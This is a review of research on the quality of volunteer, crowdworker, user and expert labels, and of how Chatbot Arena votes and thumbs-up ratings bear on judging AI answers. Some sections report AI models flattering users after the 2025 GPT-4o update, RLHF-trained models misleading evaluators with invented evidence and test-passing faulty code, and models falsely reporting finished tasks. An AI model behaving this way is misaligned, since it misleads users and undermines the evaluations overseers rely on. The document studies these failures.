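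*Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing* (Klie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which volunteers relabelled data that crowdworkers had already labelled. Given a claim and an argument, they judged whether the argument supported the claim, opposed it or was not a valid argument about it. In about two months, 98 volunteers supplied 1,481 labels. Students from university courses matched the existing labels 92% of the time, people from mailing lists 90%, people from Twitter 85% and people from LinkedIn 69%, though only four came from LinkedIn. These figures exclude items that volunteers chose to skip.

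This project used the crowdworkers' own labels as the correct answers, after someone had resolved the disagreements. A volunteer who answered correctly where those labels were mistaken would have been marked wrong, so the study doesn't show which group was more accurate. It is more useful as a warning that the supply of volunteer labels can be unreliable, since eight of the 98 volunteers produced more than a third of the labels and activity on most channels faded soon after each appeal. Klie and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Tsueng and colleagues that compared the two groups directly and found that volunteers did about as well as paid workers at finding medical terms in scientific texts.

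*Crowdsourcing for rating image aesthetic appeal* (2014) compares paid and volunteer crowds' ratings of how attractive images are. These ratings have no right answer, so they cannot show which crowd is more accurate.

| Study | Task | Volunteers | Paid workers | Another difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Marking dips in starlight | Precision 0.66, recall 0.52 | Precision 0.64–0.71, recall 0.45–0.50 | Website and tutorial |
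| Gandhi and colleagues | Spotting patterns in wetlands | 89.6% | 70.4% | Number of votes, dates |
| Krause and Kizilcec | Labeling pictures | No significant gap | No significant gap | Game format |
| Krause and Kizilcec | Writing questions | Rating of 0.92 | Rating of 0.78 | Players could skip items |
| Borromeo and Toyama | Judging comments | 76.3% | 76.1% | Personal invitations |
| Borromeo and Toyama | Copying details of papers | 89.6% | 27.1% | Volunteers read Japanese |
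| Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich | Answering quizzes | Better than the paid workers | 68% for the best worker | Advertising aimed at people who knew the subject |

### Why volunteers sometimes did better

There is better evidence for self-selection and prior skill than for the explanation that volunteers take more care because they believe in the project. To test that explanation, a researcher would have to pay a random half of one pool of people and keep everything else the same. None of the comparisons in the table did this.

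In Quizz, unpaid users who did badly tended to leave after a few questions, while those who did well kept going. Paid workers who did badly kept answering because they earned money for each answer or hour. Krause and Kizilcec suspect that something similar happened with their games. The picture game attracted 837 players and the harder game, which involved writing questions, only 238, although both got similar ratings on the gaming sites. People who would have disliked writing questions probably didn't play.

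Weak labelers probably drop out only if they notice that they are doing badly. Quizz could tell people whether their answers were right. Gandhi and colleagues describe no such feedback for the wetland photographs, and found no correlation between how many photographs people labeled and how accurate they were. A buyer of paid work can remove weak labelers by testing workers on gold items and keeping only those who do well.

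Prior skill is hard to separate from self-selection, because people tend to choose subjects they know. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich used this tendency by telling the advertising network which visitors had given useful answers. The network then began to show advertisements for the medical quizzes on health websites, including the Mayo Clinic's. In a separate test, the researchers ran two campaigns for the same quiz with equal budgets, but aimed only one at people interested in the subject. The targeted campaign brought in 2,866 answers and the other 279. The targeted answers contained 12 times as much information in total but only about a fifth more per answer, by the researchers' measure, which depends on how often a person is right. Targeting therefore helped mainly by finding people willing to answer many questions.

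How workers are paid also matters. Healthy Gulf paid each worker a flat $1.30, so a worker could collect the full fee after carelessly labeling one photograph. The workers labeled 106 photographs each on average, compared with 65 for volunteers who saw no progress counter. The flat fee evidently did not make most of them leave early, but it gave them no financial reason to look closely. In the planet experiment, workers paid by the minute had a precision 8 points higher than workers paid by the mark. Volunteers were within 6 points of every paid group, so the method of payment made more difference than whether labelers were paid at all.

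In the wetland project, Healthy Gulf recruited many of the volunteers and its experts supplied the trusted answers. If volunteers had absorbed the organization's idea of what erosion looks like, they would match its experts more often without being better at recognizing erosion. A survey gives some reason to doubt this, though only 38% of volunteers answered it. The 91 who said they were members and the 249 who said they were not had the same accuracy, 79.0%. Gandhi and colleagues considered fatigue as a reason why this was so far below the volunteers' overall 89.6%. A simpler explanation may be that the overall figure comes from majority votes, which correct many individual mistakes.

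Difficulty could also explain why the gap varies. Volunteers did better than paid workers on the harder of Krause and Kizilcec's two tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues see a similar pattern across earlier studies. But they count the planet search, where paid workers kept up with volunteers, as a simple task, and it was hard enough that every group missed about half of the dips. Paid workers can apparently do as well as volunteers on a hard task if their pay does not reward haste.

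Motivation may still play a part, but paid workers can care about their work too. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, many said they were unsure whether they were doing a good job. Some worried that a rejection would damage their record on the platform, and others did not want to hand in bad data. Unpaid people are not always careful, either. Borromeo and Toyama describe a 2013 study by Goncalves and colleagues in which people who counted malaria-infected blood cells on public displays for free were less accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Klie and colleagues cite Phillips and colleagues (2018), who found no significant difference in quality between students who took part for course credit and students who got nothing.

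### How accurate volunteers are in citizen science

Citizen science projects, in which members of the public collect or label research data, have often checked volunteers' work against professionals'. These comparisons give broader evidence of volunteers' accuracy, but they don't show how volunteers compare with paid crowdworkers.

*Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reports that volunteers in ecology typically identify species correctly 70–95% of the time. Accuracy varies with the species and the volunteer's experience. In Snapshot Serengeti, where volunteers name the animals in photographs from Africa, newcomers were right 78.5% of the time on average, but most people who had labeled hundreds of photographs exceeded 90%. Volunteers identified giraffes and zebras more accurately than aardwolves or antelopes that look alike. In a study of plants,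 volunteers were right about 82% of the time for easy species and 65% for hard ones.

Professionals make mistakes too. Their accuracy was 88% in the same plant study, and experts were right 96.6% of the time on the Serengeti photographs. Under ideal conditions, experienced observers in aircraft recorded only 68% of the moose known to be in an area of Alaska. If a single professional supplies the trusted answers, some correct labels will therefore be marked wrong. Kosmala and colleagues recommend measuring how often professionals agree with each other before blaming volunteers for differences between the two groups.

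Their review is optimistic and relies on examples. In *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017) instead collected every comparison they could find in ecology and environmental science from before 2014, for a total of 1,363 comparisons from 63 studies. They set standards for accuracy that they call relatively low. Of the comparisons reported as percentage agreement with professionals, 55% reached 80% agreement. Of those reported as correlations, 51% reached 0.5, and of those reported as significance tests, 62% showed no significant difference.

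The last figure probably makes volunteers look better than they are, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. When the researchers pooled the tests, the differences between volunteers and professionals were significant overall. Yet 73% of the studies' abstracts described volunteers' data favorably and only 13% unfavorably, so someone who reads only the abstracts will think too highly of the data. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest that the abstracts were so favorable because study authors often made several comparisons and could emphasize the tasks that went well, and because they did not share a definition of words like "reliable".

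Agreement with professionals was about 20% higher in projects that trained their volunteers, and 68% higher where the volunteers had an economic or health stake in the results. It was also higher in projects that kept volunteers longer, but about 13% lower when people took part repeatedly rather than once, which is hard to reconcile with the Serengeti results. The statistical model explained only about a fifth of the variation, and projects with training may have differed from the others in many ways.

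Results vary so much between projects that their average is a poor forecast for a new one. Even a small pilot is more informative. If a group labels 100 items with known answers and gets 90 right, its true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%.

### Paid platforms in 2026

Most of the direct comparisons used Mechanical Turk, which has closed, or CrowdFlower, which no longer exists under that name. Workers can now also ask a chatbot for the answer. Two 2026 papers give some idea of what buyers get from paid workers today, but neither includes volunteers.

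For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 people in the United States through the platform CloudResearch Connect. Each person classified 20 texts by written rules from earlier research. Although the researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and careless work, the workers were less reliable than language models on the same kind of task. For simple classification by written rules, a buyer unhappy with paid workers may therefore want to test a model before building a volunteer community.

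*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with local students at deciding whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. Students were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Both groups were paid, so if the students really were better, the reason must be who they were or how carefully the researchers recruited them.

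The crowdworkers' labels initially appeared to cost $40.98 per 100, compared with $68.75 for the students'. But the researchers also had to pay people whose work they discarded, so 100 usable labels from crowdworkers cost $93.33. The researchers calculated that crowdworkers were cheaper per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 against $85.13, but they used the price before discards. At the price of usable labels, 100 correct labels from crowdworkers cost about $136.

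## Volunteers and users who rate AI answers

Citizen-science volunteers mostly judge things they can see. They can recognize a giraffe from a photograph alone, but an AI answer about a tax rule seldom contains the evidence needed to check it, so a volunteer has to know the subject or look it up. Volunteers' good record with images therefore may not carry over to AI text. Unpaid people have judged AI text on a large scale through the OpenAssistant project, the public voting site Arena, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside chatbots.

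### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a 2023 attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. More than 13,500 people contributed, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). The volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, so most of the "assistant" answers came from people rather than models.

The website split the work into small tasks so that even volunteers who soon left contributed something. One person wrote an opening request, others replied as the assistant, and others continued as the user. Typically, three volunteers reviewed each message for spam, rule-breaking and quality, and three ranked the competing replies. Their instructions were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, look facts up, and skip a reply if they could not tell whether it was right.

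The project merged the rankings with ranked pairs, an election method that counts how many people prefer each reply to each other reply. It then accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B both beat C three to none, and A beats B two to one. The merged ranking is A, B, C.

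Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. They earned some of the points for a reply only if others ranked it highly, and they could lose points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most reports and negative labels.

The volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. But only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversations were complete, and 52,159 had only an opening request with no reply. Volunteers wrote so many opening requests that the site held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. A project that lets volunteers choose their tasks may get far more of one kind of work than it can use.

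A few "power users" supplied a significant share of the data. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The organizers recruited respondents through the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, so very active contributors were probably more likely to answer. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data may reflect the values and interests of these people.

Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organizers banned those they caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but accepted that some of this text probably remained.

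The rankings also didn't match the reward model's task, because volunteers had ranked answers written by people, while the reward model had to score answers written by an AI model. OpenAssistant's RLHF version of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored higher than a version trained only on example answers on two benchmarks and lower on two others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this mismatch partly explains the mixed results. A developer who wants a reward model should therefore have volunteers rank answers from the model it is training.

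Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in October 2023. Willison (2023) reported in *4th November 2023* that other teams had used the project's data, but the organizers could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. Volunteers saved the project wages, but it still needed servers and people to check the contributions.

### How a blind vote becomes a ranking

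Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, and later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. She can vote for either answer, call a tie or say both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't easily influence her. Visitors get free use of leading models in return for their votes.

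Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. This is the formula that developers use to fit reward models, except that here each score belongs to a whole AI model rather than to a single answer. Arena's published scores use a scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((A − B) / 400))

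In early September 2026, Anthropic's claude-fable-5 led the general ranking with 1507 points and Moonshot's kimi-k3-max was twelfth with 1489, 凤凰网 reported. With an 18-point lead, claude-fable-5 should beat kimi-k3-max in about 52.6% of votes that have a winner, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) is about 0.526. The second-place model had 1505 points, which was a tie because the leader's score had a margin of error of 5 points.

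Arena's software chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. This lets it compare two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. But a single score per model cannot show that one is better at code and another at poetry, so Arena also publishes separate rankings. The scores also cannot show whether any model is good enough, because adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

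### Who votes, and on what

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Most conversations (77%) were in English. Topics included poetry, code, mathematics and medicine, and no topic accounted for more than about 1% of the prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that prompts typed into a chat website may not resemble specialized or commercial use.

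Voters select themselves by deciding to visit, choosing what to ask and deciding whether to vote. In spring 2025, the Search Arena section tested models that can search the web. It drew 11,650 users from 136 countries and recorded 24,069 conversations but only 12,652 votes (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, *Search Arena*, 2025). Nobody knows how votes on the other conversations would have changed the results.

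Some researchers have collected the same kind of vote from people with relevant knowledge. In Copilot Arena, programmers compare code suggestions in their own editors, and SciArena collects votes on answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) describes a similar site for data-science reports.

### How far votes match expert judgment

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of the same comparisons. The students, whom the paper calls experts, did not know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. Every comparison included an answer from GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models.

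| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Users' agreement with each expert | Agreement between experts | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the users' votes are of decent quality, but the agreement figures are weak evidence for this because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. Leaving ties aside, someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have matched the experts 83–89% of the time, more often than the users did. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from about −0.07 to 0.42 between users and experts. Between the experts themselves, it was about 0.5 when GPT-4-Turbo was compared with Llama but only 0.16 when it was compared with GPT-3.5, so the experts were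 not a very reliable standard either.

Users still put the models in the same order as the experts, though by a smaller margin. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50% without changing which model is ahead, so a large number of unreliable votes can produce a correct ranking. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer do not cancel out, so more votes will not correct the ranking if one model's errors are harder to notice than another's.

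In Miroyan and colleagues' smaller check, three experts judged 100 Search Arena comparisons and agreed with the users on 68% of those without a tie, compared with about half expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because many prompts have no single correct answer.

### Length, tone and citations

Long answers tend to win votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated the size of this effect by adding style coefficients to the Bradley-Terry model used to score the AI models. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. They also added coefficients for headers, bold text and lists.

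Length had by far the largest effect. Once the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena later added tone and emojis to the analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and controlling for tone lowered Grok-3's ranking. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

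These corrections can go too far. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the analysis counts some of its quality as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that varied length at random could separate the effects of length and quality.

The votes on citations are harder to defend. Search Arena users preferred answers with more citations that supported the text, which is reasonable, but they favored citations irrelevant to the claim almost as strongly (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations, and their results are also correlations. The most likely explanation is that many users see a link but do not open it.

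Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 Arena comparisons and found that accuracy was the attribute users valued most. However, a language model scored the accuracy, so the study shows that users prefer answers an AI rates as accurate. Users' tastes also differed widely, and a public ranking averages over these differences. The researchers estimated that a system that used only the prompt to choose among ten models' answers would beat the best single model 54% of the time, and one that also knew the user's tastes would win 65% of the time.

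### Voters who become harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that Arena voters became stricter about unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed models. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Individual voters, identified imperfectly by internet address, grew stricter, and people who started voting later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts did not explain the rise. Voters probably came to expect more as better models appeared.

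Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons are therefore safer than approval rates for tracking quality over time. A company that watches only the share of answers its users like could conclude that an unchanged model is getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old models in the test as a reference. When they adjusted each model's results for the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

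### Arena in 2026

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on users' feedback. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, and users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons.

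Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but it sells services to developers whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove bias. Because anyone can vote, the site also has to guard against people who try to rig the results.

Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. These behaviors are more relevant to oversight than general preference is, but they are harder for casual users to judge, because users can catch a false report of finished work only by inspecting the work.

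A rating site can close even if it has many users. Yupp, a competitor founded in 2024, attracted more than 1.3 million users and had some AI developers as paying customers, but it closed in March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

### Why a satisfied user may not have checked

Users are the best judges of whether an answer suits them, because only they know exactly what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. But they may be poor judges of whether it is correct, often because they asked about something they didn't know. The Berkeley students needed several minutes to check a pair of answers, and nobody pays users for that time. Users also usually vote before they have run the code or followed the advice. Because they write their own prompts, a voting site generally has no gold items it could use to tell them when they chose the wrong answer.

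Some users vote without reading both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small voting site that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models. The organizers checked whether each voter had had time to read both answers, and applied a few other checks. They excluded 394 of the 1,685 votes for failing these checks.

Even careful readers can miss plausible mistakes. Researchers checked 50 conversations for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught a fabrication. Poor writing is easier to notice, and evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

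Paid labelers also overlook errors, as Anthropic's did in 2022 when they preferred answers with broken links. But an employer can require labelers to open the links, pay them for the extra time and test whether they did it. A company can ask its users to open the links too, but it has little power to make them.

### How user feedback helped make ChatGPT flattering

A developer learns even less from a thumbs-up than from an Arena vote, because the user may have seen only one answer. The ratings also come only from users who choose to click. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, whose training had used these clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

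OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem.

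Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). The real weights are not public, but the example shows how a useful signal can do harm when it has too much weight.

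OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the rating buttons. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried the new model in a live test and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The live test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass.

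OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. Problems with its behavior led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when user data looks good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and let interested users try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is defensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less reliable, because a user who enjoys a flattering answer has no reason to complain.

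### Labels from games

Games can collect labels from people who would not otherwise volunteer for a labeling project. Millions of players have labeled biological data through Borderlands Science, a puzzle inside the shooting game *Borderlands 3*, and Project Discovery, inside the space game *EVE Online*. *Playing the Data* describes how researchers can combine the players' noisy solutions to train models that align biological sequences or sort data into clusters.

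These tasks suit a game because software can score a move immediately, for instance by how well the sequences line up. Software can't score an AI answer to an open question this way. Rewarding players for agreeing with each other would let them earn points by guessing what is popular. OpenAssistant's leaderboards had a mild version of this problem, because some points depended on other volunteers' rankings.

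### Using these labels for oversight

Votes and clicks are evidence about a community, in Coyne's sense, which here means the people who chose to use the product and respond. A developer can use them to decide how formal a chatbot should be or to find topics where it frustrates people. They do not give users authority over what a model may do, because the people who respond are not representative and were not asked about this.

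An Arena ranking is useful for choosing a general chatbot if the gap between two models exceeds the margin of error and remains after controlling for style. A hospital or law firm would learn more by having people who know the subject judge answers to a few hundred of its own prompts.

Thumbs-down clicks are most useful for finding conversations that may have gone wrong. A developer can have reviewers read a sample of these and look for the cause. The reviewers also need a random sample of the other conversations, including some with a thumbs-up, or they will miss errors that users didn't notice and flattery that users enjoyed.

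Volunteers who follow written rules, as OpenAssistant's did, can also write and rank answers for training. If a project wants them to judge facts, it should test them on items with known answers and let them skip what they do not know. Where a mistake could hurt someone, a developer can still train a model's tone on users' preferences, but should base the reward for correctness on tests or people that can establish what is correct.

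## When the question needs an expert

On many language tasks, a few crowdworkers can replace an expert. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had ten Mechanical Turk workers label every item in five tasks that experts had already done. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines that six experts had also rated. They scored how much anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise each headline expressed, and how positive or negative it was.

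The researchers measured how well one expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' ratings, then counted how many workers' ratings they had to average to match that correlation. They needed four on average, and all 7,000 worker ratings cost $2. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short (a correlation of 0.689 against 0.711), perhaps because the experts agreed with each other most about fear.

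In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 sentences. Their majority differed from the experts' answer key on only one sentence, by nine votes to one, and the key was wrong because it had classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

Anyone who reads English can do these tasks, so workers' mistakes mostly came from haste or personal quirks. Averaging their labels reduces both kinds of mistake, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the workers has.

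### Signs that more people will not help

One sign that a question needs an expert is that non-experts agree on the wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 deliberately hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) and tried them on 90 undergraduates. The students averaged 47%, slightly worse than chance, and on one question only 19% were right. A buyer who saw 81% of students choose the same answer might take it as settled, and asking more students would only make the wrong majority more certain.

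Instructions can also lead labelers to agree with each other but answer inaccurately. In *With or Without the Crowd?*, Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023) had four trained students and 150 untrained crowdworkers classify tweets about abortion. Labelers agreed with each other 78% of the time on average but matched the researchers' answers only 62% of the time. Students matched the researchers 83% of the time on whether a tweet supported abortion rights, and crowdworkers did so 74% of the time. The kind of question affected accuracy much more than who answered it, so a buyer who sees high agreement but low accuracy should rewrite the unclear categories and train the crowdworkers before paying for experts.

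The buyer also needs an expert, at least for the answer key, if nobody on staff can write gold items before labeling starts. Without gold items, the buyer can't tell a good labeler from a bad one. Non-experts may still be able to do most of the labeling. Once a chemist has written down the product of a reaction, a careful crowdworker can often check whether a model's answer matches it.

### Novices, practitioners and a geophysicist

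Novices can see patterns in images of underground rock but don't know how to interpret them. A fault is a break where layers of rock have moved past each other. Engineers who want to store carbon dioxide underground need to find faults because the gas can leak through them. In *CRACKS*, Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024) had 26 Mechanical Turk novices who had watched a five-minute video, eight graduate students who had worked with such images, and one geophysicist mark faults in the same 400 images.

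The researchers trained fault-detecting models on different people's labels and tested each model against the geophysicist's labels. The score below runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model's boxes overlap better with the geophysicist's.

| Labels used for training | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Geophysicist, 40 images | 0.425 |
| One novice, 400 images (average) | 0.219 |
| One graduate student, 400 images (average) | 0.278 |
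| All novices and graduate students, merged | 0.354 |
| One novice, then the geophysicist (average) | 0.460 |
| One graduate student, then the geophysicist (average) | 0.466 |

Merging the labels of all 34 non-experts helped, but the resulting model still did worse than one trained on a tenth as many images labeled by the geophysicist. The best models trained first on a non-expert's labels and then on the geophysicist's. A buyer with a limited budget may therefore do better to combine a small set of expert labels with a large, cheap set from non-experts than to buy only one kind.

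The comparison favors the geophysicist, because the same person supplied the test answers, and a second geophysicist might have drawn some faults differently. That bias less easily explains the difference in confidence. Novices said they were certain about 48% of the faults they marked, compared with 24% for graduate students and about 11% for the geophysicist. A buyer who kept only the labels people were certain about would have kept a much larger share of the novices' work than of the geophysicist's.

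### Wrong answers that persuade

Unlike a rock image, an AI answer usually comes with reasons to accept it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

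The researchers compared small models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
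|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. After RLHF, they wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, such as economic statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent as long on the answers as before, or slightly longer, so they had not become lazier.

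In the first row, extra votes help before RLHF and do harm after it. If evaluators judge independently and all wrong answers are equally persuasive, a majority of nine would approve 29% of wrong answers when each evaluator approves 41%, the rate before RLHF, and 83% when each approves 65.1%, the rate after it. The effect would be less extreme in practice because real answers vary in how persuasive they are, but a majority vote is more accurate than its members only where they are right more than half the time.

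Wen and colleagues' reading task didn't require special knowledge, since ordinary readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers. For tasks like this, a buyer should give people more time before looking for experts. The models also misled people far less often when trained on the correct answers instead of on approval. Labels from hurried people can therefore teach a model to produce answers that the next labelers will find harder to judge.

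The models in that experiment were small even for 2024. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but people without the relevant knowledge still approve many of those that remain. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes students who had studied digital circuits and judged chatbots' solutions to problems on the subject. On seven questions that every model got wrong, 68% of the students' judgments called a wrong answer correct, so some training may not be enough.

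Experience with a chatbot doesn't help people much if they never learn the right answers. In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Most people who label AI answers get no such feedback unless the buyer tells them how they did on gold items.

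People may also like an accurate assistant less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people who discussed public policy with the more accurate version, or got its feedback on their emails, found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. Those conversations were mostly about opinions and style, so the ratings do not show that people mistook falsehoods for facts.

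Experts are better placed to tell whether well-written text is also correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), legal examiners graded AI-written judgments from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They praised the style and found one model's text nearly indistinguishable from a professional's. But they also found citations of nonexistent laws and of real provisions irrelevant to the argument, errors that a reader who didn't know the statutes would have missed.

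### What crowdworkers still add to a strong model

A model can now match a group of crowdworkers on some safety work, though the two make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, looking for unsafe plans by AI agents and judging whether a model was being deceptive. A vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of the items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

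The raters were much less useful on the model's mistakes than their average suggests. They were right on about 76% of the items the model got right but only 37% of those it got wrong. Many items were evidently hard for both the raters and the model. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which models still struggled, so neither average represents performance on ordinary work.

Help from the model made this worse. When raters saw three answers from the model with a reason for each, their accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the items the model got right. The researchers didn't tell raters which answer the model ranked first. Even so, on two of the datasets, when that answer was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% and 16% of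 the time.

This was not a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the fall. Still, a buyer who wants people to catch a model's mistakes should have them decide before they see the model's assessment, and measure their accuracy on wrong answers separately.

### How often experts disagree

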